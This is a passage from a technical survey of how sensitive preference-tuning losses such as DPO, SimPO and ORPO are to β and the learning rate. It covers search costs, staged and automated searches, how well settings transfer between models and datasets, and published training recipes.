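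$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } k] = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\; x_i$$

The fraction is the chance that $x_i$ is the highest of the $k$ scores drawn. With one trial the formula gives the average score in the grid, and with $n$ trials it gives the best score.

The last measure is the loss when a developer copies settings that worked for another model or dataset. Mahadik and colleagues express such losses as normalised regret:

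$$\text{regret} = \frac{s_{\text{best}} - s}{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{worst}}}$$

Here $s$ is the score of the copied settings, and the other two scores are the best and worst in the grid for the new model or dataset. Regret is 0 for the best settings and 1 for the worst. A regret of 0.5 hardly matters if the scores in the grid span only one point, but it matters if they span thirty.

The next table uses invented win rates for two methods, each trained with ten settings. Method A scores 30% with one setting and 20% with the other nine. Method B scores 30% with four settings and 15% with the other six.

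| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 30% | 30% |
| Average score | 21% | 21% |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| Expected best of 3 trials | 23.0% | 27.5% |
| Expected best of 5 trials | 25.0% | 29.6% |

The two methods have the same best score and the same average. But three random trials have only a 30% chance of including A's one good setting, and an 83% chance of including at least one of B's four. B also has the larger standard deviation, so a wide spread doesn't always mean that a method is hard to tune. For a developer who can do only a few runs, the number of good settings matters more than the spread.

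The score at the 75th percentile of the grid is roughly what a developer can expect from the best of two or three random trials. The best of two typically lands at about the 71st percentile, and the best of three at about the 79th.

### Length-normalised DPO and the Phi-3 sweep

An early study of whole grids came from Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*. They objected to the habit of comparing a new method's best run with a baseline at default settings, which doesn't tell a developer with a fixed budget which method to choose. They compared DPO, SimPO and a variant of DPO that they called LN-DPO, for length-normalised DPO. (Meng and colleagues added a similar loss to their own comparison at about the same time.)

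LN-DPO divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,\rho(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,\rho(y_l)\right)$$

Ordinary DPO applies the same β to pairs of very different lengths. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses differ by 0.1 per token. If both responses have 50 tokens, the gap scaled by β is 0.5, and the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.38. If both have 500 tokens, the scaled gap is 5 and the weight is 0.007, so the model learns almost nothing more from the pair. LN-DPO with a β of 2 gives both pairs a scaled gap of 0.2 and a weight of 0.45.

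As in DPO, the reference model gives each pair its own target margin, which replaces SimPO's constant γ. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that this might make the method less sensitive to wrong labels than SimPO, but they don't test the idea.

The researchers trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one set of conversations about safety and helpfulness and tested it on prompts from another. A separate reward model scored the answers. For each loss, they ran a grid over its own settings, several learning rates, and one or three epochs. The grids took about 86,000 GPU hours in total.

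At their best settings, the three methods had nearly the same average reward score. SimPO's was 2.7% above DPO's and LN-DPO's was 0.3% above. SimPO's responses were 23% shorter than DPO's and LN-DPO's were 16% shorter. Both methods also had a KL divergence from the SFT model about a quarter lower than DPO's.

The methods differed more at lower-ranked settings. Ahrabian and colleagues report a sharp drop between DPO's best run and its run at the 75th percentile, but no such drop for SimPO or LN-DPO. In direct comparisons, DPO's answers beat SimPO's 47.5% of the time when both used their best settings, and 44.3% at the 75th percentile. Many DPO runs learned nothing beyond the SFT model. SimPO and LN-DPO also had higher average scores than DPO over their grids.

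However, the grids differed in width. DPO's β ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while LN-DPO's ran from 1 to 3.5 and SimPO's from 1 to 2.5. The researchers widened each range until the scores levelled off or became extremely variable, and DPO's range included high values that did poorly. Some of DPO's apparent fragility probably comes from the width of its grid.

That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO's scores also varied more at lower values of β, where it did better. At a fixed β, the variation comes from the learning rate and the number of epochs, and all three methods were tested with the same values of both. Ahrabian and colleagues chose a β of 0.05 as DPO's best compromise between quality and stability, but recommended starting with SimPO, with β between 1.0 and 1.5 and γ near 1.2. These results come from one model and one pair of datasets.

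### Eight losses under one protocol

The sweep by Gorbatovski and colleagues covers more losses and more models. Four of the losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, which means they depend only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The other four (ASFT, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO) are pointwise, with separate terms that push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The sweep tested most of the losses with at least six values of β and four learning rates.

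ORPO and ASFT normally fix β at 1. The researchers first found the best learning rate at that value and then tuned β. On Llama 3.1 8B, tuning β added 3.5 points to ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.3 points to ASFT's. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it added 7.0 points to ORPO's win rate and 43.4 points to ASFT's. ASFT reached 87.2% there, so it must have started at about 44%. Anyone who had compared the losses with β left at 1 would have blamed the loss for poor results that came from the setting.

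The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Type | Best run | Mean of best three runs | Standard deviation of best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | pairwise | 28.3% | 25.7% | 2.3 |
| IPO | pairwise | 28.2% | 27.1% | 1.0 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 27.7% | 27.0% | 0.7 |
| DPO | pairwise | 26.8% | 26.2% | 0.7 |
| NCA | pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% | 0.6 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 23.2% | 22.8% | 0.4 |
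| APO-Zero | pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% | 0.6 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 20.8% | 20.3% | 0.6 |

ORPO ranks first by its best run but fourth by the mean of its best three, because fewer of its settings work well. The four pairwise losses differ little in score. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so ORPO's lead of 1.4 points over DPO could easily be chance. These small differences are the main evidence that most of the advantages claimed over DPO disappear once all the methods are tuned.

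The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses is too large to dismiss in the same way. The weakest pairwise loss beats the strongest pointwise one by 3.6 points. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, this split produces the largest difference, for a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. The same division appeared with Mistral 7B. But in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same chat data, all eight losses scored between 10.3% and 11.4%.

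Gorbatovski and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of why the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses depends on the model and the task. Adding the same amount to the scores of both responses leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but changes a pointwise loss. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to adjust the overall level of scores for each prompt, which doesn't help it rank the responses. In a toy experiment with very small networks, the two types of loss differed at intermediate sizes, and the difference shrank as the networks grew.

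Comparisons with one fixed setting per method are still common. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models with five preference methods and tested how well the results carried over to new kinds of text. They used a β of 0.1 for both DPO and KTO, with a learning rate 12.5 times higher for DPO, and a λ of 0.1 for ORPO. On Reddit summaries, their Llama model beat the human-written reference 90% of the time after SFT and DPO, and 60% of the time after SFT alone. With ORPO it never passed 65% unless they added synthetic training data. A λ of 0.1 makes ORPO mostly SFT, so it isn't surprising that ORPO and SFT alone did about equally well. The study doesn't measure any method's sensitivity, though it may be a fair comparison of the recipes as people commonly use them.

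### Cases of low sensitivity

On some tasks the choice of loss barely matters. In the Reddit summarisation experiment, seven of the eight tuned losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and ASFT had 87.2%. With 500 test posts, the standard error is about 1.3 points, which is too large to rank the top seven.

These are best scores, though, so they don't show that β is unimportant on easy tasks. In the same experiment, tuning β improved ASFT's score by 43 points. A developer can use almost any of these losses for summarisation, but only with proper tuning.

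*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence of stability across β. The method applies the DPO loss to single steps of a solution and trains a second output of the model, the value head, to estimate how promising each step is. An extra squared term pulls the policy's scaled reward gap towards the difference between the two steps' estimated values. Those values lie between −1 and 1, so the target gap cannot exceed 2.

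The policy's accuracy stayed relatively stable across different values of β, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the squared term. This explanation is plausible because the term gives the gap a finite target, much as IPO does, but confirming it would require a β sweep without the term. The method is still sensitive to γ, the margin between the values of good and bad steps. Accuracy fell when γ was zero and when it was very large. A very large γ pushed the estimates towards −1 or 1 until the value head could no longer distinguish between candidate steps.

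*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that neither β nor the learning rate mattered much when DPO was used to train a model to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The correct label was the chosen response and the wrong label was the rejected one. The model had already had nine epochs of SFT on this task, which probably left DPO with little to change. Low sensitivity in such a case may only mean that preference training has little effect.

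### Noise and the best of many runs

A sweep can also suggest differences between settings where none exist. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares several variants of DPO with ordinary DPO on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using 224 prompts and mostly one random seed. The variant with a fixed margin won 52% of the comparisons, with an interval of 46% to 59%. Another variant, β-DPO, scored 57.6%, which is inside that interval. The researchers sensibly present their sweep over learning rates and training lengths as a description of sensitivity, not a ranking.

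*Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) measures sensitivity less carefully. It reports DPO runs at three values of β on nursing notes about heart failure and evaluates them by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

| β | Perplexity | Improvement over SFT baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.20 ± 2.95 | 0.99 | 0.042 |
| 0.05 | 13.98 ± 2.87 | 1.21 | 0.012 |
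| 0.1 | 14.12 ± 2.91 | 1.07 | 0.035 |

The paper calls 0.05 a robust optimum because only that value passes a corrected significance threshold. But the p-values appear to compare each run with a model that had only a little SFT, not with the other two runs. The three perplexities differ by at most 0.22, and each has a spread of nearly 3. The data supports using DPO at any of these values but gives no reason to prefer one.

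The judge is another source of error. Mahadik and colleagues had two language models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, separately judge the chat answers of models trained with nine combinations of β and learning rate. The two judges' rankings of the settings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 for policies with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but at −0.27 for the 0.6-billion-parameter policy. The best settings for that policy depended on the judge, perhaps because its answers were too similar in quality to tell apart.

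Because of this noise, picking the best of many runs biases the reported score upward. Suppose every setting in a grid is equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On average, the highest of 7 scores will be about 1.1 points too high, and the highest of 24 about 1.6. A baseline run only once does not have this bias. The bias is smaller when all runs are tested on the same prompts, since they share part of the error, but differences between random seeds add to it.

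This affects even careful comparisons. On Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 24 combinations of β and learning rate for ORPO and 18 for DPO. They tried only 7 settings for SimPO, with a single learning rate and γ fixed at half of β, following the advice of its inventors. ORPO's best run beat SimPO's by 0.6 points. By the calculation above, ORPO's larger number of attempts could account for most of that difference.

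Averaging the best three runs reduces the effect of a single lucky score. Retraining the selected settings with new seeds and testing them on prompts not used for selection would be better. Few papers do this for every method they compare, because it adds compute to a search that already requires a lot.

### Carrying settings to another model or dataset

The best settings that Gorbatovski and colleagues found moved a long way between experiments.

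| Model and task | DPO learning rate | DPO β | SimPO β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 10⁻⁶ | 0.003 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, maths | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 20 |

The best β varies by a factor of 33 for DPO and 40 for SimPO. SimPO's best γ/β ratio was 0.8 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.05 for the larger one, on the same data. TRL's default β for DPO, 0.1, was best in only one of the six experiments.

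The best setting can change a lot between models even when reusing the old one would lower the score only slightly. If scores are nearly flat around the best setting, noise can change which value scores highest. The three best DPO runs on Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 0.7 points below the single best run. Measuring the loss from reusing old settings requires training the new model with them and comparing its score with the best score that model can reach.

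Mahadik and colleagues made that comparison for DPO. They trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a shared grid of three learning rates and three values of β. The ranking of the nine combinations could change sharply even between neighbouring sizes. They then repeated the grid with a different preference dataset and found that settings didn't transfer reliably between datasets either. They advise tuning for the particular model, data and purpose.

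The purpose matters because different settings work best on different tests. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat benchmarks and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for static tests, such as science questions and grade-school maths. Settings that did well on one chat benchmark mostly did well on the others, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on model size. Results on the static tests were barely correlated, with averages between −0.10 and 0.27. This is partly to be expected because the tests measure unrelated abilities, but a developer who tunes on one of them may get worse results on the others.

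Validation loss, the loss on preference pairs held out from training, is a poor substitute for either kind of test. Choosing the settings with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the static ones. Choosing at random would give about 0.5 if the scores were evenly spread. For the smallest model, the settings with the lowest validation loss had the worst chat score.

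### Whether the learning rate matters more

Several of these results don't show which setting is responsible for the loss in performance. In Mahadik and colleagues' grid of learning rates and β values for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the worst combination scored 295 Elo points below the best, which means the best would win about 84.5% of comparisons between the two. That gap is well over the 176 points that DPO gained at its best, but it reflects changes to both settings. The best learning rates for chat and for static tests differed by a factor of five in that model, while the best β was 0.01 for both, which suggests that the learning rate mattered more there.

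Raising β also has some of the same effects as lowering the learning rate. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sweep on a model trained with DPO to edit molecules. A higher learning rate produced larger edits, which improved the desired properties more often but left the molecule less similar to the original. A higher β had the opposite effect. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against the learning rate divided by β and found that, for each loss, the curves for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models were similar apart from small shifts. A developer who has picked too high a learning rate can therefore undo some of the harm by raising β.

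This exchange no longer holds at very low values of β. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at one learning rate, with five seeds per setting. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the final KL divergence from 0.54 to 0.83 per token, as expected from the usual view of β. But at still lower values, the policy stayed close to the reference model.

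The reason is that β multiplies the gradient. Suppose that training effectively stops on a pair once the push on its gap, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, falls below some small threshold τ. Solving for the gap gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

At the start of training the push is β/2, so if β is below 2τ the policy never starts to move. The final gap is widest when β is about 4.6τ and narrows at larger β. Kruzhilov estimates τ at about 0.0006 in these runs, so the peak is near β = 0.003. A different learning rate would change τ and move the peak. Adam masks most of this effect, but Kruzhilov found the same failure with AdamW, a common version of Adam, when β was very small.

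Whether β or the learning rate matters more is only partly answerable, because changing β also changes the effective size of the updates. That part of the answer depends on the ranges searched. For Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues varied DPO's β by a factor of 100 and its learning rate by a factor of 2, and the wider range gave β much more scope to worsen results. Mahadik and colleagues varied both by a factor of four in their shared grid, which makes the comparison fairer.

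Meng and colleagues' experience with SimPO also suggests tuning the learning rate first. But nobody seems to have measured how much of the variation in results across a large grid comes from the learning rate and how much from the loss settings, using several models and datasets and enough seeds to separate both effects from noise. Until someone does, searching over both together is safest.

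## What a search costs and how to search less

A grid search over $n$ combinations of settings has a total cost of

$$C = n\,(T + E)$$

where $T$ is the cost of one training run and $E$ is the cost of generating answers with the trained model and having a judge score them. Most cheaper searches reduce $n$ or $T$. For β there is also a way to imitate other values after a single training run.

### The price of a full grid

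Mahadik and colleagues reported the computing time for their DPO grid searches in H100 GPU-hours. Dividing their totals by the number of settings tried gives a rough time per setting. The table covers their runs on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a dataset of about 259,000 preference pairs.

| Qwen3 model | Settings tried | Training, hours per setting | Evaluation, hours per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | 23 | 41 |
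| 1.7B | 10 | 32 | 36 |
| 4B | 18 | 99 | 40 |
| 8B | 15 | 105 | 33 |
| 14B | 17 | 165 | 36 |

Training takes longer as the model grows, but evaluation takes about the same time at every size. For the smallest model, evaluation took nearly twice as long as training. Evaluation took so long because the researchers tested about eleven checkpoints of every run on eleven benchmarks, and used two judges for the chat benchmarks. A developer who tests only the finished model with one judge would need much less evaluation time.

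At this rate, a 48-run SimPO grid for the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 6,600 GPU hours, or five weeks on eight GPUs, assuming that SimPO runs take as long as DPO runs. The time depends heavily on the size of the dataset. When Mahadik and colleagues trained the same model on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, training and evaluation took about 28 GPU hours per setting instead of 139. The 48-run grid would then take about a week on eight GPUs.

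The comparison of DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO by Ahrabian and colleagues used far more compute. It took 86,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running their whole cluster of 256 A100 GPUs continuously for two weeks. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* reports that pretraining that small language model took 24 days on 384 H100 GPUs, or about 221,000 GPU hours. Comparing three loss functions on one model thus took about two fifths as many GPU hours as pretraining SmolLM3, though on older and slower GPUs.

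Their grids contained 5 combinations of loss settings for DPO, 6 for LN-DPO and 24 for SimPO. They ran each combination for one epoch and for three, which makes 70 runs per learning rate. Four learning rates would require 280 runs, at about 307 GPU hours each. SimPO accounts for more than two thirds of the runs, mostly because it has a second setting.

The grids in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) grow in the same way. The DPO grid has three values of β. The grid for a normalised version of DPO has three values of β and five of an additional setting, so each learning rate needs 15 runs instead of 3. Reusing DPO's learning rate for the normalised version would have saved runs but probably hurt the results, because the normalised version's final learning rate was about three times DPO's on all three models.

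### Searching in stages

A staged search tunes some settings first and the rest afterwards, so the numbers of candidates add up instead of multiplying. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) used one in *Pre-DPO*. In the first stage, they fixed the learning rate at 6 × 10⁻⁷ and tried seven values of β for DPO. For SimPO, they tried two values of β with six of γ. In the second stage, they trained with each of the two best settings at four other learning rates.

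| | First stage | Second stage | Total | Full grid over all five rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 15 | 35 |
| SimPO | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 20 | 60 |

The staged search takes less than half as many runs as the full grid for DPO and a third as many for SimPO. Leaving out the first-stage learning rate shrinks the full grids to 28 runs for DPO and 48 for SimPO. The saving grows with every additional setting.

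However, the first stage finds the best β for only one learning rate, and that β may not be the best at another. The win rates below are invented.

| | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 6 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01 | 24% | 27% | 20% |
| β = 0.05 | 22% | 26% | 25% |
| β = 0.1 | 19% | 23% | 29% |

A first stage at the middle learning rate keeps β values of 0.01 and 0.05. The second stage then can't improve on 27%, and the developer never tests the setting in the bottom corner, which gives 29%. This pattern is plausible because a higher β offsets some of the harm from a higher learning rate. Keeping two finalists instead of one makes such a miss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

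Pan and colleagues' results suggest that the risk is real. They tuned DPO and SimPO for four models each, and in seven of these eight searches the winning learning rate was not the one at which they had chosen β. Their procedure does not then check whether the chosen β is still the best at the new rate. That check would take only two more runs at the new rate, one with the next lower value of β and one with the next higher. All four SimPO searches also ended at a β of 2.5, the higher of the two values tried, so the best β for SimPO may lie above the range.

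The order of the stages can also affect the result. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* first tuned the learning rate with β at 0.2, then varied β at the best learning rate. The best β was 0.2. That may be correct, but the search favoured this value because it was the only one with a tuned learning rate.

The best β may also change when the reference model does, which makes a new search necessary. Pan and colleagues' method, Pre-DPO, first trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then starts again from the initial model and runs DPO with the trained model as the reference. For the Qwen2.5 7B model that had gone through SFT only, the best β was 0.005 for ordinary DPO and 0.2 for the second run, a factor of 40. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B model, it was 0.05 both times when the reference came from DPO. A developer who uses the method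 therefore has to do a second search as well as a second training run.

### Searching over a ratio

A staged search works best when the settings interact little, and a developer can sometimes reduce the interaction by choosing different quantities to vary. Bolliger and Jäger (2026) did this for a loss with a target margin, in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*.

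They wanted a model to obey the more authoritative of two conflicting instructions. Their hierarchy has five levels, from the platform's rules at the top to the output of tools at the bottom. In each preference pair, the chosen response follows the higher level and the rejected one follows the lower. The loss is DPO with a target margin that grows with the number of levels $d$ between the two instructions:

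$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta - \alpha d), \qquad \text{required gap } \Delta = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,d = \rho\,d$$

Raising β at a fixed α shrinks the required gap, just as raising β at a fixed γ does in SimPO. The gap stays the same if the ratio ρ is kept fixed instead.

Replacing α with ρ makes it safer to vary one setting at a time, which is how Bolliger and Jäger reduced the number of runs. They first set ρ to 1 and tried three values of β, then kept β at 0.1 and tried three more values of ρ, for a total of six runs. A full grid of four values of ρ and three of β would still have taken 12. They also reduced the compute for each run by training on all the data at once, instead of in the three stages of increasing difficulty that they used for the final models.

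The score they used to choose the settings barely separated the six runs, which all scored between 98.6% and 99.7%. It was the share of 1,000 held-out pairs that the policy ordered correctly, averaged so that each level distance counted equally. On pairs from neighbouring levels, which were the hardest, the winning run got 84 of 85 right and the runner-up got 83. The score rose with every increase in ρ, and the winning value of 3 was the largest they tried, so a larger ratio might have scored higher.

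A larger margin also looks less attractive in Bolliger and Jäger's final evaluation, where a judge read the models' answers. The model trained with the selected settings resolved 71.9% of conflicts correctly, compared with 81.4% for the model trained with no margin (plain DPO). However, the selected settings reduced the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 12.0% to 2.4%. The search score captured neither effect. Their best result, 83.8%, came from using the same α and β with a different margin formula, which requires a gap of up to 48, compared with 12 in the search. They didn't retune the settings for that formula.

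The share of correctly ordered pairs is an attractive score because it needs no generated answers and no judge. Mahadik and colleagues tested it on training pairs, comparing learning rates at the same β. For the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, it ranked the learning rates almost exactly as the benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00. For the three larger models, the correlations were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11. Each comparison covered only a few learning rates, so these figures are rough, but they give little reason to trust the measure for larger models. Validation loss did no better in the same study, so it seems hard to avoid $E$.

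### Smaller models, adapters and partial runs

Tuning a small model and copying the settings to a large one would reduce $T$ considerably. Training the smallest Qwen3 model takes about a seventh as much compute as training the largest. But the best settings may change with model size, as they did in Mahadik and colleagues' shared grid.

On the chat benchmarks, the rankings of the nine settings correlated at 0.70 between the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, and at 0.48 to 0.82 among the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Between the two groups, every correlation was negative, from −0.72 to −0.13. A developer who tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model and used the same setting for the 4-billion-parameter one would have done worse than by picking a setting at random. When the researchers scored the models on all eleven benchmarks, the settings they carried over this way were the worst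 available.

The 4-billion-parameter model might still serve as a proxy for larger ones, since its chat rankings resembled theirs, but a run takes nearly as much compute as one on the 8-billion-parameter model. Across all eleven benchmarks, the similarity in rankings drops to 0.23 between the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models and disappears between the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. These results come from one model family and one training seed per setting, so they can't show where small proxies stop working in general, but they suggest that copying settings from them is risky.

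Low-rank adapters also reduce the memory each run needs. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains while leaving the original model frozen. Bolliger and Jäger used adapters for both their search and their final models, so they never had to transfer settings between adapter training and full training. Nobody seems to have measured whether values of β and γ rank in the same order under both methods. Until someone does, searching with adapters is safest when the final training will also use them.

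Stopping runs early has better support. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of settings partway through training with the final ranking. After 600 of about 2,031 steps (30% of the run), the correlations across all benchmarks were 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the setting that ranked first at that point also ranked first at the end.

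A developer could use this to train every candidate for 30% of the run and finish only the best three. For the 15 settings of the 8-billion-parameter model, training would take about 690 GPU hours instead of 1,580. Evaluation reduces the saving, because the developer has to test all 15 partial models and then the three finished ones.

How early settings can be compared probably depends on the data. On UltraFeedback, the chat rankings at 30% of the run correlated with the final ones at 0.65 to 0.85. But for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the correlation was only 0.08 at 20% of the run, before recovering to 0.72. Partial runs also favour settings that learn fast, and a low β can reach its best win rate early and then decline. Keeping several candidates protects against both problems.

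The learning-rate schedule also matters, because Mahadik and colleagues took their partial results from checkpoints of a full run. They lowered the learning rate gradually over that run, so it was still high at the 30% mark. A short run in which the rate falls to zero by that point is a different test. To get the reported benefit, a developer should plan the schedule for the full run and pause it at the 30% mark.

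### Automated search

Software can also decide which combination to try next. Mahadik and colleagues compared four such methods with random search.

- TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) learns which regions contain good completed runs and which contain bad ones, then tries settings that look more like the good ones.
- CQR (conformalised quantile regression) predicts both the performance of an untried setting and the uncertainty of that prediction.
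- ASHA (asynchronous successive halving) starts many runs, compares them at fixed points and continues about half each time.
- BOHB combines a model that proposes settings, as in TPE, with early stopping of weak runs.

Mahadik and colleagues configured ASHA to compare candidates at 400, 800 and 1,600 steps. If 16 candidates start and exactly half survive each comparison, two complete the run and the search takes about 13,700 steps in total, or 42% of the 32,500 steps needed to train all 16 to the end.

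Testing the search methods with new training runs would have taken a lot of compute, so the researchers simulated them. They fitted models to predict performance at settings between those they had already tried, then ran each search method on the predictions 25 times with different random seeds. They used four ways of predicting the missing values to check that the result didn't depend on which one they chose.

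With a budget of about two full runs, no method did detectably better than random search, because the budget usually ran out before the methods had learned anything. With about 16 full runs, only CQR clearly beat random search under all four predictions. Its advantage was 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations of a benchmark's scores across settings. The other methods gained at most 0.10.

These gains are small. They were largest for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, whose runs take the most compute, and nearly absent for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The landscapes were predicted from only 10 to 18 real settings per model, each trained once, so a real search might encounter sharper peaks and more noise. The budgets also leave out evaluation, which favours ASHA and BOHB because they need scores for unfinished models as well as finished ones. For a search over β and the learning rate alone,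 random search with early stopping seems a reasonable choice for anyone who doesn't want to set up extra software.

### Published recipes

Many developers avoid most of the search by starting from hyperparameter values that someone else chose. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open language models, fixed β and searched over the learning rate and the amount of preference data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that performance rose with more training up to a point that depended on the task, then fell. A single run for their 32-billion-parameter model used 64 to 128 H100 GPUs, so every setting left out of the search saved a lot of money.

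Several groups have used length-normalised DPO with a β of 5. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) searches over three learning rates and three batch sizes but keeps β at 5. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same β to train the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) searches over both β and the learning rate, but stays near the published defaults.

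| Recipe | Loss | β | Learning rate | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, 7B reasoning model | length-normalised DPO | 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | learning rate, dataset size |
| *Olmo 3*, 32B reasoning model | length-normalised DPO | 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | learning rate, dataset size |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B instruction model | length-normalised DPO | 5 | 10⁻⁶ | learning rate, dataset size |
| *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* | length-normalised DPO | 5 | 10⁻⁶ | learning rate, batch size |
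| Pan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | DPO | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | β, then learning rate |
| Mahadik and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, chat | DPO | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | β and learning rate together |

Length-normalised DPO and ordinary DPO put β on different scales. For two responses of equal length $L$, length-normalised DPO with a β of 5 behaves like ordinary DPO with a β of $5/L$, which is 0.025 for 200 tokens, 0.01 for 500 and 0.005 for 1,000. For answers of typical length, published values such as 5 and 0.01 are therefore closer than they look. Copying a β of 5 into ordinary DPO would raise the deviation penalty by a factor of several hundred.

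The wide use of a β of 5 is weak evidence that 5 is the best value, because most of these recipes did not test any alternative, and a recipe that copies its β from another adds no evidence. The learning rates do come from searches, and they vary a lot. Those of the two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models differ by a factor of 12.5, although both models use the same loss and β. A rate that suits instruction following may be much too high for a model that writes long chains of reasoning.

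*Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a third-party summary of a training guide, recommends a learning rate for preference training about ten times lower than the SFT rate, such as 10⁻⁶. The recommendation accompanied APO-Zero, one of the pointwise losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared. The recipe in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* follows this rule of thumb, with 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for DPO. But Pan and colleagues' best DPO rate for the Llama 3.2 3B base model was only half their SFT rate. In *WildTrace* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can detect a model's training data, the DPO rate is 80 times lower than the SFT rate. These ratios differ enough that the rule is only a starting point for a search.

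Copying settings makes sense when the starting model and preference data stay the same. *WildTrace*, for example, trained Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter SFT model on the preference data that Olmo 3's makers had used, with the same loss settings and learning rate. Copying settings to different data is much riskier. Mahadik and colleagues compared nine settings across eleven benchmarks, training the same starting models on Dolci-Instruct-DPO and then on UltraFeedback. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best settings on each dataset were the worst of the nine on the other. The best settings on Dolci-Instruct-DPO were a β of 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while the best on UltraFeedback were a β of 0.04 and a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶.

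Several of these best values are at the edge of the range tested. A β of 0.01 was the lowest that Mahadik and colleagues tried, and the two UltraFeedback values were the highest in that grid. When the best value is at the edge, the optimum may lie beyond it, and the next step that takes the least compute is to test one more value in that direction.

### Changing β after training

A developer can also train at one β and imitate other values of β when the model generates text. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives this method from the same formula for the ideal policy as DPO.

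Dividing β by some factor $m$ changes the multiplier on each response's probability from $e^{r/\beta}$ to $e^{mr/\beta}$, which is the old multiplier raised to the power $m$. And the old multiplier is already known, apart from a constant, because it is the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. Therefore

$$\pi_{\beta/m}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi_{\beta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]^{m}$$

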